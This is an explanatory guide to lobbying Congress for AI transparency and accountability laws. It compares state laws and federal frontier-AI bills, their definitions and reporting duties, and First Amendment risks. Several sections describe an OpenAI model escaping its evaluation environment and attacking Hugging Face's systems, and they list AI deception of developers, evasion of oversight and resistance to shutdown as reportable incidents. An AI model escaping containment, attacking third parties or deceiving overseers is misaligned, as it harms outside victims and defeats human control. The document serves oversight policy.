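# Lobbying the US Congress for transparency and accountability laws on AI

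## How Congress makes law and where AI bills stand

Lobbying Congress for AI transparency and accountability laws means trying to persuade members of the US House and Senate, and their staff, to put legal duties on the companies that build the most capable AI systems. As of early December 2026, no federal statute requires those companies to disclose their safety practices, report dangerous incidents or accept outside audits. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws with some of these duties, and members of both parties in Congress have published bills that would create federal ones. Any bill that has not become law when the current Congress, the 119th, ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

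Most of the proposals concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Legislators usually define these by the computing power used to train them. The heaviest duties generally fall on large frontier developers, companies that train such models and have annual revenue above a threshold, typically $500 million.

A transparency duty requires an AI developer to disclose information to the public or the government. The developer may have to publish a safety framework, which sets out how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models, or a transparency report with each new model, covering the model's uses, limits and safety testing. It may also have to report critical safety incidents to a government office within a set number of hours or days. An accountability duty requires the developer to let someone check its conduct and to answer for failures, for example through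 an annual outside audit, a fine or liability in court. In practice the two overlap. California, for example, requires a company to publish its safety framework and fines it for departing from the published text.

### Members, staff and leaders

Only a member can introduce a bill or vote on one, but staff do most of the work of judging proposals. A House member may employ no more than 18 permanent staff, split between Washington and the home district, and the aide who handles technology usually covers several unrelated subjects too. That aide is normally a legislative assistant, who reads bills, meets outside groups and drafts a recommendation for the member. The legislative director supervises the legislative assistants and decides which bills the office spends time on. The chief of staff runs the whole office and weighs how much a position would hurt the member with constituents or party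 colleagues. Titles vary, and Senate offices have bigger staffs whose aides cover fewer subjects each, but a request generally goes from the legislative assistant to the legislative director and then to the chief of staff.

Committees have their own staff, who work for the chair or for the ranking member, the senior member from the minority party. These staff know the subject better than most personal-office aides, and they negotiate the text of bills line by line. The chair decides which bills get a hearing and which get a markup, the meeting where committee members amend a bill and vote on it. After that, the Speaker and majority leader decide which bills reach the House floor, and the Senate majority leader decides which reach the Senate floor.

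Even when a bill has an enthusiastic sponsor, several people can stop it by doing nothing. Even members who specialize in AI have to petition their leaders. On September 16, 2026, after an OpenAI agent carried out cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, ten House members from both parties wrote to the House leadership asking for urgent action. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026), they pointed out that committees had already approved "dozens of bipartisan bills" on AI. Those bills had not been scheduled for the House floor.

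### From draft to statute

The FRONTIER Act, the main bipartisan House bill on frontier models in 2026, is a convenient example of the early stages of lawmaking because it went through them in public.

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) began as a discussion draft, which is text that sponsors release for comment before formally introducing a bill. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the draft, which is dated June 2 and has blanks for the bill number, committee and statement of purpose. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison of the draft with state laws, lists workforce development, AI literacy, cybersecurity and international standards among its subjects, alongside the rules for frontier models. The draft drew an immediate reaction. Roll Call's *Bipartisan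 AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered the proposal to displace state law for three years and quoted a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

Seven weeks later the sponsors introduced a narrower bill under a new name. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the result, calls the draft's whistleblower protections its best-thought-out provision and objects that the introduced bill dropped them entirely. An outside group that liked the draft would have had to read the new bill to learn that they were gone.

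A bill gets a number and a public record when it is introduced. The FRONTIER Act became H.R. 9925 on July 23, 2026, with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Sponsors often also publish a section-by-section summary, which many aides will read instead of the bill. The summary for H.R. 9925, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), explains that a "critical safety incident" covers theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, loss of control, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer.

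In the House, the Speaker then refers each bill to the committee or committees with jurisdiction over its subject. H.R. 9925 went to Energy and Commerce and to Science, Space, and Technology, each to consider the parts within its field. When a bill goes to two committees, its supporters have to satisfy two chairs and two sets of specialists. A committee that takes a bill seriously will usually hold a hearing with witnesses, and then a markup. If the committee votes in favor, it "reports" the bill to the full chamber.

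Most bills never get that far. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list last updated on August 3, has 27 entries in its section on civil liberties and consumer protection. Twenty-five had only been introduced, one had passed the Senate, and one had become law. These counts suggest that introduction means little by itself, though they aren't odds for frontier bills, which Steptoe lists elsewhere.

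House leaders can bring up a bill with wide support under suspension of the rules, which limits debate to 40 minutes, bars floor amendments and requires a two-thirds vote. Otherwise, the Rules Committee normally sets the terms of debate, and the bill needs only a simple majority. Most bills that pass the Senate do so by unanimous consent, which any senator can refuse. Without it, supporters normally need 60 votes to end debate. Both chambers must then agree on identical text, either by sending amendments back and forth or through a conference committee of members from each. The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

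Congress can pass a bill quickly when nearly all members agree, as it did with the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the only enacted statute on Steptoe's list. The act makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people, including AI-generated ones, without their consent, and it gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a notice. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent in February 2025, the House passed it 409 to 2 in April, and President Trump signed it on May 19. A bill can also advance as part of a larger one. In June 2026 the House passed the KIDS Act, a package that, as Steptoe notes, included a formerly separate bill on chatbot disclosures to minors.

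Laws on technical subjects usually leave the details to an agency, which works them out after the bill is signed. The July FRONTIER Act would give a new Under Secretary of Commerce 180 days to write rules, including rules on the minimum contents of a safety framework and the licensing of independent verification organizations, private bodies that would audit developers.

### How AI bills reached this point

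The first prominent attempt in Congress to impose general duties on AI was the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019, from Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker and Representative Yvette Clarke. It would have had the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, require large companies to assess their automated decision systems for bias, accuracy and privacy. It never came to a vote. The bill dealt with software that decides on loans or job applications, and catastrophic harm from general-purpose models entered the debate mainly after the release of ChatGPT. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that government should license the most powerful models. The subcommittee's leaders, Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, published a licensing framework that September. In December 2024 a group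 of senators introduced S. 5616, which would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office. It lapsed within weeks when that Congress ended. Hawley and Blumenthal tried again in September 2025 with a bill to make developers submit advanced systems to federal evaluation. By then some in the industry were asking for disclosure rules themselves. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reported that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had urged Congress to make developers disclose their testing methods and publish plans for reducing risk. The incidents of 2026 then made the subject more urgent, and the number of frontier bills rose quickly from June onward.

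### The three state laws

Congressional drafters had state bills to work from. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compared six state bills with European, international and company frameworks. It found four elements in all of them: a safety framework, at least partial publication of that framework, an assessment of each model's risks, and measures to reduce those risks. It also found that the most demanding state proposals had failed, while more modest ones, close to what leading companies already did, had become law.

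In September 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. A year later Newsom signed another Wiener bill, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on January 1, 2026. SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. These developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model, and large frontier developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert the authorities within 24 hours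 if they find an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer.

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's SB 53. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reported that the state had already opened registration for large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's ordinary one. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. CSIS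 points out that the act, unlike SB 53, has no whistleblower protections.

Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026, and it too takes effect at the start of 2027. It requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and undergo annual independent audits. The other two states considered requiring audits but dropped the idea. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) identifies SB 315 as the first state law to require these audits, which begin in 2028.

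Legislators in New York and California found it easier to enact transparency than accountability, which is relevant to anyone asking Congress for a similar audit duty. According to CSIS, New York's bill originally required outside evaluation, but the requirement met fierce opposition and was not in the signed text. California's legislators added one to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before final passage, so developers must disclose whether they use outside evaluators but do not have to use them. Illinois did pass an audit mandate, though no developer has yet had to undergo an audit under it.

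Some support for the state model comes from the political right. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls mandated transparency the right starting point because AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. That argument is useful to anyone approaching a Republican office. But there is still little evidence of how the state model works in practice, since only California's law is in force, and it took effect less than a year ago.

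### The federal proposals

Three proposals have dominated discussion since mid-November. On November 19 Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, in a statement carried by Targeted News Service. The same day Sara Jacobs (D-California), Celeste Maloy (R-Utah) and Don Beyer (D-Virginia) published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. Beyer said in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that they were still seeking input on the text "in coordination with committees of jurisdiction". A discussion draft followed about two weeks later. On December 3 Senator Adam Schiff (D-California) announced the introduction of the MONITOR Act in a release also carried by Targeted News Service.

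The table gives the position of these and four other bills on December 5, 2026.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Chamber | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Obernolte (R-CA), Trahan (D-MA) and four others | House | Introduced July 23, 2026 | In committee at last record, September 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan (D-MA) | House | Summary released November 19, 2026 | Revised proposal; Obernolte not a sponsor |
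| SAFE AI Act | Jacobs (D-CA), Maloy (R-UT), Beyer (D-VA) | House | Outline November 19, 2026; draft text early December | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff (D-CA) | Senate | December 3, 2026 | Newly introduced |
| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act (H.R. 8094) | Beyer (D-VA) | House | 2026 | Introduced; later action unconfirmed |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Hawley (R-MO), Blumenthal (D-CT) | Senate | September 2025 | Introduced; later action unconfirmed |
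| AI Incident Reporting Act | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

Anyone who plans to cite one of the last three in a meeting should first look it up on Congress.gov, the official record. A bill's formal stage also determines what an advocate can ask for. A member can cosponsor H.R. 9925 today. The SAFE AI Act has no number yet, so an advocate can usefully ask for changes to the draft or for a member's promise to be an original sponsor when it is introduced.

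Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, an issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer, judge the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three recent proposals and the only bipartisan one, with a single Republican backer. The July version of the FRONTIER Act had equal numbers of backers from each party and would have overridden the California, New York and Illinois laws. The revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, but for now it is no longer bipartisan. Obernolte has not signed on to it, although Trahan says they are still talking.

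Several other efforts overlap with these, including the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced on the same July day as the FRONTIER Act. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), from Lieu's office. The bill is a little surprising because CSIS, whose analysis ran through June, had concluded that the kill switch had lost its backing after the veto of SB 1047.

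Senators have been working on their own proposals. In September negotiators were drafting a bill that would impose a legal duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Ten days later, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* on a separate disclosure measure that the FTC would enforce. In October the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a framework for catastrophic AI risks, and on the same day a House Democrat proposed a draft to make it easier to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The Senate framework has no bill number, but it may matter more than some proposals that do, because its author's party takes control of Congress in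 January.

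## Choosing disclosure duties and whom they cover

A group that asks Congress for transparency has to decide what information it wants, who should receive it and which companies must supply it. Current proposals include safety frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports, a registry of developers, summaries of training data, and monitoring of AI systems that help to build better ones. An unwilling company could satisfy most of these duties on paper while revealing very little, and a few words in the bill often determine whether it can. The most useful text for studying this wording is the FRONTIER Act as Obernolte introduced it in July 2026, available in full on Trahan's House website.

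### Safety frameworks

Under the July bill, a large frontier developer would have to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that applies to all its frontier models. In it, the company would have to explain how it sets risk thresholds (the levels of capability at which it considers a model potentially catastrophic) and how it tests whether a model has reached them. It would also have to explain how it uses the results to decide whether to release a model or use it internally, how it protects model weights, and how it responds to safety incidents. The company would have to publish the framework within a year of enactment or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

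A published framework is a promise that others can hold the company to. Regulators can bring a case if the company breaks it, and researchers can compare it with other companies' promises.

The weakness is that the company writes its own commitments. The bill requires "information relating to how" a developer does each of these things, but leaves the thresholds to the developer. A company could pick a threshold that no model is likely to reach for years, then follow its framework fully without changing how it works. It could also loosen the framework shortly before a launch. The developer must publish a justification for any material change, but has 30 days after the change to do so, and the model may be on sale by then.

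The main safeguard is the regulations on minimum contents that the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write. The bill requires these regulations to cover every item on the statutory list but gives almost no guidance on how demanding they should be. An advocate could ask for a sentence requiring thresholds specific enough for an outsider to judge whether a model has crossed them, and for a requirement that the justification for any change be published before the change takes effect.

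### Transparency reports

A transparency report describes a single model. The July bill would require one from every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, "before, or concurrently with" the release of a new or substantially modified frontier model. Much of the required content is basic product information: the release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions. The valuable items are the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how much outsiders took part.

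The bill requires developers to report only assessments "conducted pursuant to the frontier AI framework at issue", and only large frontier developers must have a framework. A smaller developer without one would seem to have no assessments to report, and could comply with the leaflet items alone. A short amendment would close this gap by requiring the developer to disclose any assessment of catastrophic risk it has made, or to state that it has made none.

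A company would not have to issue a transparency report for a model it keeps for its own use, because the bill defines deployment as making a model available to a third party. Large frontier developers would instead send the Under Secretary a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. The government, but not the public, would therefore learn something about the most advanced systems before their release.

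Developers could also redact parts of what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security or their "risk-prevention mechanisms". The last phrase is broad enough to cover much of what a safety researcher would want to read. Developers would have to explain each redaction, keep the redacted text for five years and send the Under Secretary a full copy. The government could therefore read what was redacted, but outside readers still could not.

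The bill also bars false statements, but only if a developer makes them knowingly and on subjects the transparency report must cover. California's SB 53 goes further and prohibits materially misleading statements about whether a large developer is following its framework.

Senators Chris Coons (D-Delaware), Katie Britt (R-Alabama), Brian Schatz (D-Hawaii) and James Lankford (R-Oklahoma) chose a different agency, the FTC, to enforce their September disclosure bill, as Gold reported. The FTC has lawyers and investigators who already pursue companies for misleading the public, so it suits disclosures meant for customers. Staff at Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models and could make better use of a technical report, such as one on a model's ability to write malware. A group should choose between the two agencies based on who it wants to read the disclosures.

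### Incident reports

Incident reports are for alerting the government when something has gone wrong, while frameworks and transparency reports describe what a company plans and what it has tested. The July bill would require a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident to the Under Secretary within 72 hours after it "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has occurred. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to alert law enforcement within 24 hours. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports. Members of the public, such as an employee or the victim of an attack, could also file them.

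Prompt reports would let officials warn other likely targets and notice when several companies have the same problem. But the bill requires each report to include only the date, the reason the event qualifies, whether it involved internal use of a model, and anything the Under Secretary later adds by regulation. Advocates who want more detail could ask for the bill itself to require a description of what the model did, which systems it reached, and how the developer responded.

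The public would see even less. Starting by January 1, 2028, the Under Secretary would send Congress an annual report with anonymized and aggregated information on incidents. Because there are few frontier developers, anonymizing a small number of incidents could mean leaving out most of the detail. According to PolicyRisk, a bill-tracking site, the bill would also exempt auditors' assessment reports from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request government records.

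The June discussion draft used California's 15-day reporting deadline, while Illinois, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes, adopted the same 72 hours as New York. Companies can fairly argue for the longer period because engineers are still working out what happened in the first days after a security failure, and a rushed report may be wrong. But a warning that arrives after two weeks may be too late to help the next victim. Congress has already used 72 hours for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, in a 2022 law that also counts from when a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred. Requiring a short first report and then a fuller one meets most of the companies' objection to a shorter deadline, and the July bill allows developers to amend what they file.

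Representative Nathaniel Moran, a sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, has proposed a middle course. *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, from his office, describes a bill that would have developers report dangerous activity to the Secretary of Commerce within seven days of discovering it and add details later. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) dates what appears to be the same bill to June 25, 2026. For the most serious incidents, Commerce would have to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committee chairs within 48 hours. That provision may appeal to members who learned of recent incidents from the press.

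Moran's list of reportable matters is broader than the FRONTIER Act's. It includes a model's attempts to evade oversight or resist shutdown, theft of weights, and the discovery of a dangerous capability, such as the ability to help attack critical infrastructure. A developer must report such a capability even if nobody has misused it. But developers have to report only what they discover, so a company that tests less will have less to report. This kind of reporting duty works best alongside a duty to test.

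### Ownership, training data and self-improvement

The July bill would also create a registry. A large frontier developer could not "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" without filing a current disclosure statement with the Under Secretary and paying a fee. The statement would list the company's names and addresses, a contact for official inquiries and its main owners. Officials would know whom to call in an emergency and could spot foreign or hidden control. The registration provisions give the Under Secretary no power to reject a complete statement, so this is closer to a filing requirement than a license to build AI, though opponents may call it a license.

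For a privately held company, the bill requires the name of every beneficial owner who holds 5 percent or more, or did at any time in the past five years. For a publicly traded company, it requires only the names of those who own 50 percent or more, and many such companies have no owner that large. An investor in a private company could also keep several holdings just below 5 percent through separate entities, unless the rules combine them. The Under Secretary would publish a list of the companies that have filed, without their contact details, but the text does not make clear whether the list would include the owners. The June draft had no registry, although the Future of Privacy Forum pointed out that New York and Illinois require similar filings.

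Writers want training-data disclosure so they can learn whether a company used their books, and researchers want it so they can learn whether a test's questions were in the training material. California's AB 2013, in force since January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI offered to Californians to post a summary of their datasets, including the data's sources, whether it includes copyrighted or personal material, and when the company collected it. Because the law requires only a high-level summary, a developer may be able to list its sources as "publicly available web pages and licensed data," which wouldn't tell a novelist whether the company used her books.

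The federal frontier bills contain little on training data. Under the July bill, neither the safety framework nor the transparency report has to describe it. The June draft had a modest provision on the subject. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes a pilot program in which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, would design a template for documenting models and their data.

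Beyer's AI Foundation Model Transparency Act is the natural bill to support for anyone who wants more disclosure. Beyer and Representative Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat who has since retired, introduced a bill of that name in December 2023. It would have directed the FTC to set standards for what developers must disclose about training data, the model's limits and its testing, and its coverage would have depended partly on how much people used a model. A group that supports the 2026 version, H.R. 8094, should compare the two texts before relying on those features. Copyright owners will be interested in the bill, which gives it more allies but also involves it in a copyright dispute that safety groups may prefer to avoid.

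AI self-improvement is the newest subject for disclosure. In August 2026 Representatives George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, introduced the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act. According to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from Whitesides' office, CAISI would track how well AI systems can do AI research and test models for that ability before release. Federal evaluators could also request a company's internal figures on how much development work its systems complete without human review. The sponsors were responding to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

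Those figures could give officials early warning of a sudden acceleration inside a company, which no published document would do. But the bill ties the requests to testing agreements between developers and the government, so a company that signs no agreement would apparently not have to answer them. Evaluators who may "request" a number also can't necessarily insist on it. The measure is also easy to manipulate. If an engineer clicks "approve" on every AI-written change without reading the code, the reported share of work without human review falls to zero.

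### Which companies and which harms count

The June draft and the July bill both adopt California's threshold for a frontier model, more than 10^26 computing operations in training. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for every token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. A model with one trillion parameters would therefore reach the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. The July bill also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by splitting training into stages.

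Computing power is a convenient measure because a company knows roughly how much it will use before training begins. But it is crude, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, and they can train a small model on the outputs of a large one. A dangerous model may therefore fall below the 10^26 threshold in a few years. Under the July bill, the Under Secretary "may by regulation increase" the threshold but cannot lower it, even though the bill also requires a level that covers the models that present catastrophic risk. Adding "or decrease" would resolve the contradiction, but industry would reasonably object that small developers could then face new duties without a vote in Congress.

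Revenue tiers exempt universities and start-ups from the costlier duties. In the June draft, a company needed more than $50 million in revenue to count as a frontier developer and more than $500 million to count as a large one. A well-funded company with nothing to sell could have trained the world's most capable model without having to disclose anything. The July bill removed the lower revenue test and redefined the upper tier. A "large" developer now has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months. A "very large" developer, which faces extra outside checks, has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending.

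This only partly closes the gap. A large developer must meet both tests, so a laboratory that spends $5 billion and sells nothing would still not have to register or publish a framework. If it never released a model, it would not have to publish a transparency report either, and its only disclosure duty would be to report incidents. An advocate who thinks such laboratories are risky could ask to change the "and" between the two tests to "or".

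| | California SB 53 | June draft | July FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Revenue floor for a frontier developer | None | $50 million | None |
| Who must publish a framework | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months |
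| Harm must arise from a single incident | Yes | No | Yes |
| Loss of control reportable without injury | No | Yes | Yes |
| Deception of the developer reportable | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ordinary reporting deadline | 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours |

Smaller drafting errors can also matter. The July bill combines the revenue of a developer and its "affiliates" so that a company can't divide itself to stay under a threshold. But it defines an affiliate as a company that controls, or is controlled by, another "through an intermediary". Read literally, that excludes a subsidiary the developer owns directly. Several cross-references also point to lettered subsections of the definitions section, which has only numbered paragraphs. Pointing out such errors is an uncontroversial way for an outside group to help congressional staff.

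The definition of catastrophic risk limits what the whole scheme covers. The July bill requires a "foreseeable and material risk" of harm to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage, the same thresholds as California's, "arising from a single incident". The incident must also involve a model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Falls in share prices don't count as damage.

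If criminals used a model to carry out 1,000 ransomware attacks that each caused $2 million of damage, the total would be $2 billion. But if each attack counted as a separate incident, none would come near the threshold. The Future of Privacy Forum observed that the June draft didn't have the "single incident" wording. That draft might therefore have allowed the losses to be added together. The same question of whether to combine harms arises when a chatbot contributes to many suicides.

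The narrower wording, which counts only harm from a "single incident", is defensible. Any product with a billion users will be connected with more than 50 serious injuries somewhere, so a law that added them up would turn a rule about catastrophes into a general product-safety law. Groups worried about mass attacks can accept the narrower wording, perhaps with a clarification that a coordinated campaign counts as one incident, but groups concerned with everyday consumer harms probably need a different bill.

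### Testing the definitions on the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped the company's evaluation environment and attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the breach first, and OpenAI published an account five days later. The Office of Rep. George Whitesides, without naming the companies, says the system "autonomously compromised a third party's production systems" and that no federal agency had advance visibility into it. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, called the escape "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors" in a release from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan on the day the bill was introduced.

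Whether OpenAI would have had to report it depends on the law. This analysis assumes that the model exceeded the compute threshold, which is very likely, that nobody was hurt, and that the damage was far below $1 billion.

SB 53 was in force at the time and was written for this class of model, but it probably didn't require OpenAI to report one of the year's most discussed AI incidents. California counts loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a breach of a company's servers causes neither. The law's deception provision has no injury requirement, but it applies only when a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. In the congressional descriptions, the model broke out of a test and attacked someone else. If OpenAI's records showed that the model also misled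 the people monitoring it, the incident could be reportable, provided the test wasn't designed to provoke that behavior.

The June draft would probably have covered it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, an event could qualify without causing actual harm, and OpenAI would have had 15 days to report it to CAISI. But the draft left out deception, so a case in which a model deceived its developer without escaping might have gone unreported.

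The July bill leads to the same result more clearly, because it lists "Loss of control of such model" as a critical safety incident without requiring injury or damage. OpenAI would have had 72 hours to report to Commerce. If it already knew the facts when Hugging Face went public, that report would have been due before OpenAI published its own account. A 15-day deadline would have left it at least another week and a half.

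OpenAI's lawyers would still have had arguments. The bill defines 22 terms but not "loss of control", which leaves a real ambiguity. A company could argue that it lost control only of a test environment and could have shut the model down at any moment. It could also argue that a frontier model must be one "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce", and that a model under internal evaluation is neither. That second argument looks weak, since the bill calls for incident reports to state whether internal use was involved.

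Defining the term would settle it. But if the definition covers every time a model acts outside its assigned environment, Commerce may receive thousands of reports about stray web requests. If it requires that the developer be unable to stop the model, it may exclude the Hugging Face attack. One workable definition would cover any case in which a model gains unauthorized access to someone else's system, whether or not the developer could have ended the run.

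Moran's bill would cover the incident most directly, because it lists attempts to evade human oversight. However, its duties apply only to models that meet capability thresholds set by the Commerce Department, so the department would have had to set those thresholds before the incident.

The result for the November revision of the FRONTIER Act will depend on the full text, which was not yet out when Trahan released the summary. Once it is out, an advocate should first check whether loss of control still counts without injury and whether the bill defines the term. The bill may also gain a new duty. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that after the incident, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add language on containing models.

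Subramanyam's request points to a limit of incident reporting. Even a perfect report would have reached Commerce after the attack, and Whitesides had complained about the lack of advance knowledge. The July bill's quarterly summaries of internal risk come closer to providing that knowledge, if companies write them candidly.

### The First Amendment problem

A law that requires a company to publish a document compels speech, which the First Amendment restricts. Companies have used this argument successfully against other disclosure laws and are likely to use it against any federal AI statute. How a court rules depends heavily on which legal test it applies.

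The test most favorable to disclosure requirements comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). A lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, and Ohio required the advertisement to add that they might still owe costs. The Supreme Court upheld the requirement. Under *Zauderer*, government may require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its services if the rule is reasonably related to a legitimate interest and isn't unduly burdensome. Most product labels pass this test easily. The interest in *Zauderer* was preventing deception, but in a 2014 case about country-of-origin labels on meat, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. held that other interests can also qualify.

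*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) limited when *Zauderer* applies. California had required licensed pregnancy clinics that opposed abortion to post a notice saying that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice concerned the state's services rather than the clinics' own, and because abortion is a controversial subject. It treated the notice requirement as a content-based regulation of speech, which normally faces strict scrutiny. Under that standard, the government must show that a law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The majority said it wasn't questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings or factual disclosures about commercial products.

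Supporters of AI disclosure would put it in that last category, because a framework describes a company's own procedures and a transparency report describes a product it sells. Opponents would answer that any claim about whether a model could help kill 50 people is a contested prediction, and that forcing a company to publish one makes it take part in a political argument about AI. Each view fits some of the disclosures. A release date is a fact, but a statement that a model's catastrophic risk is acceptable is much closer to an opinion.

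Two decisions of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, give opponents some support. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the court held that requiring online businesses to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material probably violated the First Amendment, because it forced companies to give opinions on a contested subject. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, decided a few weeks later, it ruled against a law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and extremism. Both laws dealt with what people may read or say online. An AI safety statute deals mostly with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so a court would have good reason to treat it differently, but might not do so.

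The closest test so far is a lawsuit over AB 2013, California's training-data law. In December 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in federal court to block the law. The company argued that the law compelled speech, was too vague, and took its property without compensation, because disclosing its datasets would destroy trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal district judge declined to suspend the law while the case continued, so it stayed in force. The ruling is encouraging for supporters of disclosure, but it was preliminary and concerned only one company's request. Before citing it in a meeting, a group should check the docket for later rulings and any appeal.

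### Drafting for a court challenge

The safest duties require a company to disclose facts it already has, such as the date of an incident, the tests it ran, and the scores. If a law requires a judgment about whether risks are acceptable, it can assign that judgment to someone other than the company. The July bill does this for the largest developers it covers by having a licensed outside body assess whether mitigation is adequate. The company would have to cooperate, but it wouldn't have to publish a view it disputes.

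Reporting to the government instead of the public also helps, because the company sends no message to its customers and the government can more easily defend the rule as ordinary regulation. Drug makers and airlines routinely report safety problems to federal agencies. But confidentiality doesn't fully protect a rule. The children's assessments in *NetChoice* were confidential documents for the state attorney general, and the court still objected to them because their contents mattered more than who would read them. Confidentiality also prevents journalists, customers and rival researchers from checking the reports.

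The July bill divides its duties roughly along these lines. Developers publish their frameworks and the reports that accompany products, and send incident reports and summaries of internal risk to Commerce. Tying public reports to a product's release brings them closer to the commercial disclosures in *Zauderer*. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan shows that frontier duties start from the amount of computation used in training. That objective measure is also easier to defend than a rule triggered by the opinions a model expresses. Letting companies describe their practices in their own words and redact real trade secrets also lightens the burden.

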